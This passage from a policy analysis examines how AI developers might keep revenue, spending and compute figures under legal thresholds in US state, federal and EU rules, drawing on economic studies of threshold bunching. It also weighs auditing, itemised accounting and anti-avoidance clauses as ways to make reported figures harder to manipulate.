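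Counting affiliates can add revenue from companies that have nothing to do with AI. If a venture fund owns most of a small AI laboratory and most of a payments company with $600 million in revenue, the laboratory becomes a large frontier developer in California. If the law is meant to spare firms that can't afford to comply, this is the wrong result unless the fund would pay the laboratory's compliance costs.

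### Joint ventures, partners and single-run companies

Suppose two companies, each with $300 million in revenue, set up a joint venture that they own equally. The venture has $150 million in revenue and trains a model using more than 10^26 operations.

- Under financial reporting rules, neither parent consolidates a venture that they control jointly. Its revenue stands alone at $150 million, below California's threshold.
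- Under the tax percentages, neither parent owns more than half, so the result is the same.
- Under American merger-notification rules, a shareholder with exactly 50% has control. Both parents would then be affiliates, and the total would be $750 million.

New York partly addresses this problem. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) still defines a person to include joint ventures and groups acting in concert, so the state could treat the parents and the venture as one developer with $750 million.

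That definition also closes a gap in the compute test. Affiliates count towards a large developer's size, but the test of 10^26 operations applies to each developer separately. If one sister company ran the first 45 days of the example run and another the last 15, they would use about 7.7 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^25 operations, both below the threshold. Under California's wording and the FRONTIER Act's, each could argue that it isn't a frontier developer, which would make its size irrelevant. In New York, the two would be a group acting in concert.

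A company's total excludes the revenue and spending of its contractors and minority investors. A laboratory that pays a cloud company $1.5 billion for development compute counts that payment, but not the cloud company's revenue or AI spending, even if the cloud company holds 30% of the laboratory's shares. This is sensible for suppliers. The treatment is less clear when a company hires a contractor to train a model on the contractor's machines, because either could be the one that "has trained" it.

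The easiest structure to abuse is a new company formed for a single training run. Three investors could each put up a third of $400 million, have the company train a model, and take free licences to it. The company would have no revenue and no controlling owner. In California it would be a frontier developer with light duties, and its $400 million in spending would be well under the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold.

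Accountants dealt with a similar device after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. American practice had let a company keep a special-purpose entity off its balance sheet if outsiders supplied equity worth as little as 3% of the entity's assets, and Enron hid debts in such entities. Under the current rules, a company must consolidate an entity if it directs the activities that matter most to the entity's results and stands to gain or lose significantly from the entity, whatever its share of the votes. A similar rule for AI would combine the single-run company's revenue and spending with those of any investor that chose the model's design and took most of the benefit. It would not do so if the three investors actually shared the design decisions and the benefit equally.

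Under New York's first text, a buyer of all the intellectual property in a finished frontier model became the large developer and took on the duties. The amended definitions have no such rule, so a company that buys a model from the firm that trained it may not be a frontier developer.

### A rich laboratory with nothing to sell

The AI laboratory Safe Superintelligence announced in 2024 that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and by April 2025 it had raised $3 billion. A laboratory like that could spend all the money on training and, without revenue, never become a large developer under California or New York law.

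The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold is only about $17 million a year, but a laboratory that sold nothing would still be exempt from the heavier duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample has no revenue condition, which seems better because a company can lose control of a powerful model even if it uses the model only internally.

Whether a laboratory exceeds the FRONTIER Act's $50 million revenue threshold might depend on whether bank interest counts as revenue. The Act refers to "gross revenues" without defining them. American tax law generally includes interest in gross receipts, while an ordinary company's income statement shows it separately from revenue. A laboratory that holds $3 billion at 4% and has no other income could therefore have gross revenues of $120 million a year or zero.

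### One year or several

California and New York measure revenue over a single calendar year, so a developer with $510 million in sales could avoid the heavier duties for a whole year by postponing a $20 million contract from December to January. Under the FRONTIER Act's monthly test, postponing a payment by a month usually delays the duties by only a month.

Tax law generally measures a company's size over several years. The OECD's global minimum tax, an agreement to tax large multinational groups at 15% or more, applies to groups with consolidated revenue of at least €750 million in two of the previous four years. When groups merge, the rules add up their earlier revenues, so the new group can't claim to have no revenue history. The US test for small-business tax treatment averages gross receipts over three years, combines the receipts of companies under common control, and scales receipts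 from short tax years up to twelve months.

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $100 million in 2025, its first year, followed by $450 million, $620 million, $480 million and $700 million in the next four years. With a $500 million threshold, three of these methods would treat it as follows.

| Year | Previous calendar year | Average of previous three years | Two of previous four years |
|---|---|---|---|
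| 2028 | Covered ($620 million) | Not covered ($390 million) | Not covered |
| 2029 | Not covered ($480 million) | Covered ($517 million) | Not covered |
| 2030 | Covered ($700 million) | Covered ($600 million) | Covered |

The single-year test covers the developer first but drops it after one weak year. The OECD's method is stable but covers the developer two years late. That delay matters little for a tax on established multinationals, which were large long before the tax existed. But AI developers can grow from almost nothing to billions in three years, and averaging delays the duties most for the fastest-growing ones.

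The FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion over 36 months also averages out to $333 million a year. This low average partly makes up for the delay. A developer that spends $50 million, then $200 million, then $800 million in successive years crosses the threshold in the third year, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's annual test would not cover it unless it planned to spend over $1 billion the following year. Their test of planned spending covers a newcomer with a large budget sooner, but a regulator has to find out what the company plans to spend.

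A rule could instead cover a developer after one year above $500 million and stop covering it only after two years below. The developer in the table would then be covered continuously from 2028, and postponing a contract for a few weeks would no longer be enough to end its coverage.

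## How firms have behaved near accounting thresholds

Companies near a legal threshold postpone contracts and write leases that stop just short of a percentage test, among other responses. Tax, labour, securities and banking law have had size thresholds for decades, and economists have worked out from companies' figures how many of them avoid a rule. Some of these studies can also distinguish companies that changed their business from those that changed only their paperwork.

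### Measuring avoidance

When companies avoid a rule that applies from a certain threshold, more of them than expected end up just on the favourable side and fewer just on the other. Economists call this bunching. Suppose a law puts duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, and that without it the number of companies would fall steadily with size. If companies avoided the law, there would be more of them just below $500 million than that steady decline predicts, and fewer just above.

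| Revenue | Companies without the law | Companies with the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $460–480 million | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| $480–500 million | 95 | 155 | +60 |
| $500–520 million | 90 | 50 | −40 |
| $520–540 million | 85 | 65 | −20 |
| $540–560 million | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The 60 extra companies below the line match the 60 missing above it, so about a third of the 175 companies that would have had between $500 million and $540 million have moved below it. In real data, economists can't observe the counts without the law, so they estimate them by fitting a smooth curve to the bands well away from the line or by using years when the rule didn't apply. They also look for spikes at amounts with no legal meaning, which would point to some other cause.

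The width of the gap gives a rough estimate of what companies expected the rule to cost them. The companies that moved furthest gave up almost $40 million of revenue. If they would have earned a 10% profit on that revenue, avoiding the rule cost them nearly $4 million a year, and they presumably expected the duties to cost about as much. This estimate holds only if they really sold less, because a company that sold $540 million and reported $499 million gave up no profit.

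A company can get below a threshold by shrinking, by describing the same activity differently, or by splitting into smaller units that are each below it.

### Research spending in China

The clearest measurement of relabelling comes from InnoCom, a Chinese tax break that cuts a firm's income tax rate to 15% if it spends enough on research. The standard rate was 33% until 2008 and 25% afterwards. From 2008, small firms had to spend 6% of their sales on research to qualify, medium-sized firms 4% and large firms 3%, so here firms benefited from being above the threshold. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011.

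Each size group had a spike only at its own threshold. Large foreign-owned firms, which already paid low rates before 2008, showed no spike until the reform ended those rates. In 2011, large firms in the affected range reported 25% more research spending than on the smooth curve, medium-sized firms 17% more and small firms 10% more.

Part of the increase came from firms relabelling other expenses as research. Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, along with office salaries, travel and equipment. At the threshold, the other administrative expenses suddenly drop, by 0.8% of sales for large firms. A large firm with sales of 1 billion yuan needs 30 million yuan of research to qualify, and the drop suggests about 8 million of that was previously counted as ordinary office costs. Using a model of how firms choose between doing research and relabelling, Chen and colleagues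 estimate that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled.

The paper mentions other explanations for the drop. Some firms may have actually moved money from administration to research, or started to record research they had previously overlooked. Either would make the true share of relabelling lower.

Firms could also have raised the ratio by understating their sales, but Chen and colleagues found no sign of this. The tax authority has the invoices of a firm's customers and suppliers, and managers may not want to look bad by reporting low sales.

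### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour rules start at 50 employees. In the 1990s and 2000s, a firm of that size had to set up a works council to represent its staff, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found a spike in the number of firms with 49 employees and a sharp fall at 50 in the tax returns of French manufacturers. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47.

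"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" examines French labour rules that take effect at 50 employees. It treats the spike in the number of firms just below that size mainly as a real change, caused by productive firms that had stopped hiring. Above the threshold, there is a gap in the distribution that extends to about 59 employees, which the paper uses to estimate that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. It puts the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

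Garicano and colleagues also checked whether firms were splitting into subsidiaries to stay small. The spike appeared among independent firms too, so splitting couldn't explain all of it. When they added up the subsidiaries in each group, the break at 50 was weaker, which suggests that some groups kept their units small.

They doubted that firms simply lied about their headcount, because false reports could bring heavy fines and prison sentences, and France had about one labour inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*. They rebuilt each firm's headcount from its payroll records, using the same definition as the tax return, and found that the spike disappeared.

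The share of firms that reported too few employees jumped from about 50% to about 70% once the real number reached 50. Firms with 50 employees tended to leave out one, firms with 51 tended to leave out two, and so on, so they reported exactly 49 more often than honest mistakes would explain.

The difference between the two records probably explains the behaviour. Firms are fined for errors in the payroll records, but no tax depends on the headcount in the tax return, so inspectors give it little attention. The tax return headcount is also the one the public can see, and a union looking for firms without a works council has little other information to use. The share of firms with a council or an election under way rises from about 25% to 60% when the reported headcount passes 49.

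The two studies disagree about the payroll data, in which Garicano and colleagues still saw a jump at 50, though a smaller one. They also found that hours per employee rose by about 3.6% just below the threshold, as if firms were using overtime instead of hiring. But a firm that reported 49 people and had 51 on its payroll would also show about 4% more hours per employee if the hours came from the payroll and the headcount from the tax return. If relabelling explains most of the spike, the estimated cost of 3.4% of GDP is unreliable, because it assumes that firms above the threshold comply and that those below it are actually smaller.

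### Listed companies and banks

Some American disclosure rules depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. From 1992 to 2008, companies with a float below $25 million could publish shorter reports. Since 2002, those below $75 million haven't needed an outside auditor to check their internal controls, and since 2012 a $700 million threshold has applied to newly listed companies. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) collected the floats that companies reported between 1994 and 2018. They found that companies bunched below all three thresholds while the rules applied, but not in the comparison years or at three amounts with no legal meaning.

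Companies just below a float threshold had more debt than companies just above it, because they had paid more to shareholders and borrowed to replace the money. They invested as much, and their insiders held as large a share of the stock. They were also more likely to release bad news in the second quarter, but not in the third. By law, the float is measured at the end of the second quarter. Ewens and colleagues estimate from this behaviour that the rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value.

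The companies truthfully reported smaller floats, but their businesses had not changed. A real change in the measured quantity can therefore leave what the rule is about unchanged.

*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* finds a more modest response to the $75 million line, with some bunching from 2003 to 2009 and almost none from 2010 to 2015. The decline is puzzling because Congress made the exemption from the auditor's check permanent in 2010, which should have made a float below $75 million more valuable. The paper also warns that little bunching doesn't prove the rules are cheap, since nobody knows what it costs a company to manage its float.

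Banks seem to have responded mostly by changing their business rather than their accounting. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to test every year how they would cope with a crisis, a threshold that Congress raised to $250 billion in 2018. Before the Act, banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets were below $10 billion in 48% of quarters, compared with about 75% afterwards, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the New York Federal Reserve. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the Act's thresholds expanded their assets and lending more slowly.

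Banks also reorganise. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank critical of these thresholds, describes banks breaking up their operations, or merging to spread the cost of compliance. The Durbin Amendment limits the card fees of banks with more than $10 billion in assets, which led technology companies to form partnerships with smaller banks to avoid the limit. The Center doesn't show how common each response is.

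The banks' behaviour also depended on how much the rules changed at the threshold. In 2019, regulators replaced a single threshold at $50 billion with four smaller steps, and Siedlarek and Wang (2026) found that fewer banks bunched just below $50 billion afterwards.

### Which responses matter for AI

Firms tended to change the figure that was easiest to change. Chinese manufacturers left their sales figures alone and reclassified office costs as research spending. French firms kept accurate payroll records but understated a headcount that nobody checked. For an AI developer, the hardest figure to change is probably the number of accelerator-hours it rents, because the cloud company has its own record. Utilisation is easier to change, and so is the split between experiments and the final run, which depends on how runs are labelled, much as research spending in China depended on how costs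 were labelled.

AI developers can also get below a threshold by choosing between defensible estimates, which the French firms could not do. A firm with 51 employees had to report a false number to get below 50. The developer of the example run can get below 10^26 operations by using a utilisation figure of 38% instead of 40%, and it can defend either figure.

A real cut in training compute is the least worrying response to a threshold, at least for runs close to it. In the data that Pistillo and Villalobos use, 14.4% more compute lowers a model's loss by about 2%. If that relationship holds, cutting the example run by 3% to get below 10^26 would raise its loss by less than half a per cent. The result would be a slightly weaker model, of a kind that the legislature had already decided not to cover. Halving a run of 2 × 10^26 would raise the loss by about 11%, which a developer competing at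 the frontier would be very unlikely to accept. Real cuts are therefore likely to be small and limited to runs already near the threshold.

Relabelling has no such limit, because it leaves the model exactly as capable as before. It also gives the regulator a misleading figure. A developer that can move half of a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations into a category that doesn't count could bring the reported total down to the 10^26 threshold.

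Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways a developer could get more capability without a higher compute count. Each corresponds to one of the responses in the economic studies.

| Route | What the developer does | Closest response |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Ends the main run below the threshold and does more general training under the name of fine-tuning | Relabelling |
| Model reuse | Trains a large teacher that it never releases, then sells a smaller model that learnt from it | Reorganising |
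| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues from there, which takes fewer operations than starting again | Real change, if the rule counts both stages |
| More computing per answer | Trains a smaller model and lets it compute for longer when it is used | Real change |

Moving training into fine-tuning can keep a model under a threshold only if the rule doesn't count fine-tuning. President Biden's executive order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted, but the EU and California both count it.

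Reuse also takes forms other than distilling language models. In kickstarting, a new program learns a task partly from programs that have already mastered it. In one experiment, a kickstarted program needed about a tenth of the steps to match one trained from scratch, and then surpassed it. In reincarnation, developers use an earlier program to speed up the reinforcement learning of its successor. Pistillo and Villalobos cite savings of 10 to 15 times for matching the earlier program and 2 to 5 times for beating it. Reuse most resembles a company splitting up when the developer keeps the teacher model secret, because the compute then counts toward a model that the regulator may never hear about.

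The last route resembles what companies did when they swapped shares for debt. The developer truthfully reports lower training compute, but the finished system may be as capable as one above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computing for each answer can replace about 100 times more training. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then perform like one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times more computing for each answer can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training.

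They point out that this could be uneconomic, since every answer becomes more expensive. That would discourage a company with millions of customers much more than an attacker, who may need only a few very expensive answers to break into a valuable network. A smaller training run is therefore harmless only if the finished system is weaker too.

### Whether AI developers bunch

Public data don't yet show whether AI developers deliberately keep their runs below 10^25 or 10^26 operations. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, Epoch AI's list had around 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and none above 10^26, the threshold in President Biden's order. The same pattern would appear if developers were bunching below 10^26 or if the largest runs hadn't yet grown that far. Telling which explanation is right would require knowing how many runs would have crossed the threshold without the order,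 and there were no earlier years to compare with.

Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations is ambiguous in the same way. Kaplan attributes the growth in capability mainly to better algorithms, which would explain the figures without any avoidance. Anthropic has also asked for federal duties to start at 10^25. That would be an odd request from a company sizing its models to escape such duties, although a lower threshold would also cover more of its competitors.

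DeepSeek-V3's cost of nearly $6 million, the best-known low figure in AI, isn't evidence of avoidance either, because the model was far below the EU threshold. But it shows that totals covering only part of the cost can spread without any legal incentive.

Bunching is hard to detect in AI because many developers publish no compute figures, and regulators don't necessarily have a full set. Providers notify the European Commission of models above 10^25 operations, so the notifications leave out models just below the threshold, where bunching would appear. The French study could detect bunching because firms of all sizes had to file payroll records.

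Outside estimates are too rough to replace the missing records. Garicano and colleagues calculated how data errors affect a spike. With typical errors of about 16%, the spike was still visible, but with errors of about 65%, the effect of the rule almost disappeared from the graph. The two standard ways of counting operations differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, even when the developer has disclosed enough to use both.

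Exact figures might not be enough to detect avoidance, because there are so few runs, whereas Chen and colleagues had more than a million tax records. Suppose a researcher had perfect data on 40 runs, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a tenfold range around 10^26. About four would be between 0.8 × 10^26 and 10^26, and about four between 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^26. If developers shrank two of the upper four to avoid the rule, there would be six runs just below the threshold and two just above it. Chance alone would put at least six of the eight below the threshold about one time in seven.

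### What may not carry over

AI developers often increase compute in large jumps, whereas a French firm hires one person at a time. A laboratory that trains one large model a year and quadruples its compute each time might go from 6 × 10^25 operations to 2.4 × 10^26, with no run close enough to the threshold for a small cut in compute to bring it under. Bunching is more likely among developers whose runs have stopped growing or who release many models of similar size.

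Smaller developers also have more to gain from staying below a threshold. Ewens and colleagues found that much of the cost of disclosure rules is fixed, so that cost takes up a larger share of a small company's value. If the same is true of safety frameworks and audits, a laboratory that has raised billions has little reason to weaken its best model to save the expense, but a smaller developer with one model near 10^26 operations has more.

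Reputation can also push the figures up. A large training run can impress investors, customers and researchers looking for jobs, much as high sales made Chinese managers look good. But a low figure can impress people too, as DeepSeek showed when it drew attention for a cheap model.

A developer could also tell investors that it spent $336 million on a model, including failed runs and experiments, while reporting only the $144 million cost of the final run to the regulator. Both figures would be true, so a large public figure is weak evidence that the developer isn't minimising the one it reports under the law.

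## Rules and checks that make the figures harder to manipulate

A developer can truthfully give investors one figure and a regulator another because each figure has its own definition. Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for cost and compute accounting that would leave developers less room to choose:

1. Count all the technical costs and compute that the developer spends on the way to the final system.
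2. Leave out the cost of open resources that it gets for free.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't practical.
5. Require an itemised report that outsiders can audit.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that passing either one triggers the duties.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly.

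Casper and colleagues name two drawbacks, the regulatory burden and the security risk of giving regulators sensitive information. The security risk may be worse. An itemised report on a frontier model would describe its training recipe and failed experiments, which a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would want. An auditor could read the report at the developer's offices and send the regulator only the totals, but the regulator would then have to trust the auditor.

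The principles aren't written for any particular law and don't specify how high a threshold should be. They also don't settle how to treat near-identical models built on the same base, though Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or model families instead of individual models.

### Joining the tests with "and" or "or"

California's SB 1047 and New York's original act covered a model only if it exceeded both the compute and cost thresholds. The sixth principle would cover a model that exceeded either one. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, the dollar figure in SB 1047 was meant to exclude models developed by small companies. It would not do so under the sixth principle, because a model could be covered on compute alone.

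A threshold is easier to avoid if it joins the compute and cost tests with "and" rather than "or". The developer of the example run could get below 10^26 operations by using 38% utilisation, or below $100 million by finding a market price of $1.38 an hour. Either would be enough to avoid a threshold that uses "and", but the developer would need both to avoid one that uses "or".

Both laws priced compute at market rates, so the $100 million test works like a second compute threshold that changes with the rental price. At the example's speed, the two wordings would cover runs above these sizes:

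| Price per H100-hour | $100 million buys | Covered under "and" | Covered under "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 1.42 × 10^26 operations | Above 1.42 × 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| $1.70 (contracts, October 2025) | 8.4 × 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 8.4 × 10^25 |
| $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | 5.2 × 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 5.2 × 10^25 |

If a rule covers only runs that pass both the compute and cost thresholds, large runs are exempt when chips cost less than about $1.42 an hour. If passing either threshold is enough, a run of 6 × 10^25 operations would have been exempt in October 2025 but covered a year later because of its cost, with no change to the model. The rule would cover that developer needlessly, unless the 10^26 threshold was too high to begin with.

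Casper and colleagues argue that a developer could stay under whichever test applied by switching between data written by people, which is expensive but takes no compute, and machine-generated data, which is cheap but takes a lot. Suppose a model takes 10^25 operations, which cost $14 million, and the developer pays specialists $90 million to write training examples. Only a cost test that includes data would cover this model. Casper and colleagues also argue that each test can catch errors or fraud in the other, as invoices do for purchased data.

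The FRONTIER Act also joins its revenue and AI spending tests with "and", so a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing avoids the heavier duties. Joining them with "or" would cover that laboratory, but also a start-up with $60 million in revenue and $300 million in AI spending over three years, if the start-up had trained one model above 10^26 operations. Dropping the revenue test would cover the laboratory but not the start-up.

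Independent tests are therefore worth having when they measure different things, such as compute and purchased data. Covering some models needlessly matters less if a developer can contest its status. Erben and colleagues note that Article 52 of the EU's AI Act lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The American laws have no such procedure.

### Itemised accounts

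The itemised report in the fifth principle has an entry for each activity, such as data curation, pre-training or testing. In each entry, the developer describes the activity and its purpose, justifies any exemption or estimate, and gives the calculation and its result.

The entries are much harder to manipulate if they must add up to a total that someone else has recorded. Suppose the developer of the example run rents all its chips, and the cloud company has billed it for 174 million hours.

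| Activity | Accelerator-hours | Operations | Treatment under the seven principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 72 million | 1.03 × 10^26 | Counted |
| Abandoned attempt | 24 million | 3.4 × 10^25 | Counted |
| Scaling tests and ablations | 72 million | 1.03 × 10^26 | Counted |
| Testing for weapons risks | 2 million | 2.8 × 10^24 | Exempt, with a justification |
| Idle | 4 million | None | Adds to cost only |
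| Total billed | 174 million | | |

If a law counted only the final run, the developer could get below 10^26 by moving 3 million hours from the first row to the fourth. That would raise the testing entry from 2 million to 5 million hours, and the developer would have to explain to an auditor what it had tested. Without the total, it could leave the 3 million hours out.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a November 2026 proposal by Dean and Larsen, goes further. Companies would log every workload in a database, recording its GPU-hours, chip type, user, model and data, and publish summaries that an independent auditor had verified. The proposal is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development. A slowdown would give companies a far stronger motive to cheat than a reporting law does. Dean and Larsen think that their basic method would not withstand that pressure, but that extra auditing could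 limit the error to about 6%. That error would still put the example run anywhere from 9.7 × 10^25 to 1.09 × 10^26 operations.

Entries from different companies are comparable only if everyone measures in the same way. In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) called for compute accounting standards modelled on Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, the American rules for financial reports. A company that rents from several clouds gets a differently organised usage report from each, and these are harder to combine than accounts at several banks. CSET wanted standards bodies such as NIST, ISO and IEEE to bring industry together to agree on a common format, and cloud companies to use it. It also noted that many available tools estimate compute instead of measuring it. Three years later, Erben and colleagues still found no standard method that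 worked across model designs.

Some entries will always be estimates. Casper and colleagues compare them to fair value in financial reporting, the estimated price of an asset that may have no active market. Accountants sort these estimates by how much outside evidence supports them. Level 1 uses quoted prices for identical assets, level 2 uses other observable market data, and level 3 relies on the company's own assumptions, so companies have to disclose more about it. Compute estimates could be graded similarly. Metered hours from a cloud company would be level 1, a calculation from an invoice and a published price would be level 2, and the developer's guess at how many samples a data supplier had rejected would be level 3. A regulator could then focus on developers whose claim to be below a threshold depends on level 3 entries.

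### Checking a reported figure

Erben and colleagues review ways a regulator could test a developer's figure. The simplest is to ask for both the hardware count and the architecture count and compare them. They suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, which is much too generous for a run near a threshold. The developer of the example run, with a hardware count of 1.03 × 10^26, could report an architecture count of 1.1 × 10^25 without exceeding that gap. If the regulator then took the geometric mean of the two counts, it would get 3.4 × 10^25, a third of the American threshold. Erben and colleagues also report that honest counts rarely differ by more than a factor of two, which would be a better point to start asking questions.

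Electricity use could provide a third estimate. If each accelerator draws 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, the example run uses about 115 gigawatt-hours. A developer that reported the same electricity use but only 50 million chip-hours would be implying 2.3 kilowatts per chip, which should be questioned. Electricity use can't show whether utilisation was 38% or 40%, though, because it depends mostly on how many chips ran and for how long.

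Cloud companies already keep usage data for billing. A record of tens of thousands of linked accelerators running for two months is good evidence of a large training run, and it gives an upper limit on the run's size. The record is weaker evidence when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group. A developer could also split its work among several clouds, and about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud company for the data and submit it as proof.

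A regulator can also compare a model's test scores with its reported compute. Performance tends to improve with compute, so a model that scores far higher than expected for its reported compute deserves a closer look. This check needs no confidential technical data from the developer.

The remaining checks depend on people. Employees know which runs were labelled as experiments, and outside auditors can read logs that the developer won't publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would monitor figures including how Anthropic divides its compute. No law requires this arrangement, so Anthropic can withdraw it.

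| Check | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Comparing estimates | EU providers must document their operations, training time and energy use, and the Commission can demand the documents and fine a provider for misleading answers |
| Cloud usage data | The AI Act gives the Commission no clear power to demand it from cloud companies |
| Performance against reported compute | No specific rule, but the Commission can use it as a reason to request documents |
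| Whistleblowers | Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive; California's SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks |
| Auditors | The EU, California and New York require no audit of the compute figure |

SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, also requires them, by an auditor with no financial interest in the developer. But the auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework, and a developer that has wrongly decided the law doesn't cover it has no framework and no auditor. The compute figure therefore needs its own check, which must also cover developers somewhat below the threshold. Requiring developers to file a short report of their compute use once they reach half the threshold would do this at little cost.

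### Disregarding arrangements made to avoid the law

Tax authorities have long faced taxpayers who follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to get some shares out of a company she owned without paying the tax on a dividend. She formed a new company, had the shares transferred to it, and dissolved it six days after forming it, so that she received the shares through a corporate reorganisation. Each step was legal, but in 1935 the Supreme Court taxed her as if the new company had never existed, because it had no business purpose.

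This reasoning grew into the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. When a court finds the doctrine relevant, it recognises a transaction for tax purposes only if the transaction meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the tax saved, and the taxpayer had a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the transaction, and good faith is no defence.

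American merger law, which requires companies to notify the government before large acquisitions, has a shorter rule: the regulations disregard any transaction or device whose purpose is to avoid filing. In 2016 Canon bought Toshiba's medical-equipment business for about $6 billion. Canon took one non-voting share and options on the voting shares, while a shell company paid roughly $900 for the voting shares and held them until competition authorities had cleared the deal. The Justice Department treated this as a device to avoid filing on time, and in 2019 Canon and Toshiba agreed to pay $2.5 million each.

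An AI law could require a developer to count its compute as if it had not made any arrangement whose main effect is to keep the count below a threshold. If two sister companies split the example run so that each stayed below 10^26 operations, the regulator would ask what the handover changed. If the same staff continued training the same weights on the same chips, the handover changed only the count, and the regulator would add the two parts to get 1.03 × 10^26.

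The answer would be different if the second company were an unrelated buyer that wanted the half-trained model for its own products, or if the developer trained for 58 days instead of 60. A shorter run produces a slightly weaker model, so the developer has really used less compute.

An arrangement's effect is a better test than its purpose, because a regulator can judge the effect from logs and contracts, while proving the purpose usually requires reading internal emails. A developer that picks a figure of 38% over 40% has made no arrangement for the regulator to disregard, so neither test helps and only a fixed convention can deal with the problem.

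Such a clause makes the law less certain. California's duties can begin when a run starts, so a developer needs to know in advance whether they apply. If a laboratory stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations because a customer needed the chips, and an affiliate continued the run six months later, the laboratory's lawyers could not be sure how a court would treat the continuation. Tax lawyers complained of the same uncertainty in 2010, when the Internal Revenue Service said it did not intend to publish general guidance on which transactions the doctrine covers.

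Merger officials handle this better because their staff answer informal questions about whether a deal requires a filing. AI regulators could easily do the same for an industry with a few dozen large developers. Lawmakers can also reduce the need for the clause by counting all the compute behind a set of weights, whoever performed it, so that developers gain nothing by splitting a training run. The EU mostly does this, so it needs the clause less than California does.

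### Figures that a company wants to be high

A developer near a threshold wants to report a low figure, but is less likely to understate it if the same figure needs to be high for another purpose.

The US research tax credit could discourage developers that rent compute from underreporting it, if they had to use the same figures for the credit and the threshold. If the example run qualifies, its $144 million of rent can earn a credit of up to 14 cents on the dollar. To get below $100 million at $2 an hour, the developer would have to report fewer than 50 million hours. Using that figure for the credit would lose it up to about $6 million, which may well be more than the safety duties would cost.

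A developer's tax credit claim and compute report don't have to match today. The developer can claim the credit on every qualifying hour, including experiments, and report only the final run to a safety regulator. Large American companies' reported profit also usually differs from their taxable income, and since 2004 corporations with at least $10 million in assets have had to file a schedule explaining the gap item by item. An AI law could require a similar explanation of the gap between the credit claim and the compute report. The developer would have to give the regulator its claim, because the tax authority generally can't share returns with other agencies.

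Research on company profits suggests that opposing incentives are only a limited check on manipulation. Managers usually want high profits in their accounts and low profits on their tax returns, and some economists have proposed making companies use one figure for both. Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew (2004) studied 27 American firms accused of inflating their earnings between 1996 and 2002. The firms did so even though it meant paying about $320 million in tax on some $3.4 billion of profit that didn't exist. They could have avoided the tax by reporting less to the tax authority, but presumably feared that the gap between the two figures would expose them.

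Forcing the two figures together also has drawbacks. Hanlon, Maydew and Shevlin (2008) studied companies that the tax reform of 1986 had moved from cash to accrual accounting for tax, which brought their tax figures closer to their published accounts. Afterwards, share prices responded less to those companies' earnings, a sign that the earnings had become less informative to investors. Blaylock, Gaertner and Shevlin (2015) compared 34 countries and found more earnings management where the rules tied the two figures closely together.

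If a company must use one figure for two purposes, it will skew the figure towards whichever purpose is worth more. If staying under an AI threshold were worth $20 million to a developer, for example, it would give up $6 million from the figure's other use. Requiring two figures and an explanation of the difference is safer, because each figure keeps its own definition and the regulator still sees the gap.

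Companies can also have opposed interests in the same number. In the EU, a firm that modifies a model has lighter duties if the original model's compute was high, while the original developer may prefer a low figure. If the developer had to give the Commission and its customers the same figure, customers who modify the model would have a reason to challenge it if it looked too low.

### Updating the thresholds

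Casper and colleagues recommend quarterly or half-yearly reviews, because a counting rule that works for one generation of models may miss most of the compute in the next. Erben and colleagues suggest two reviews a year and favour a permanent expert body that can act between reviews.

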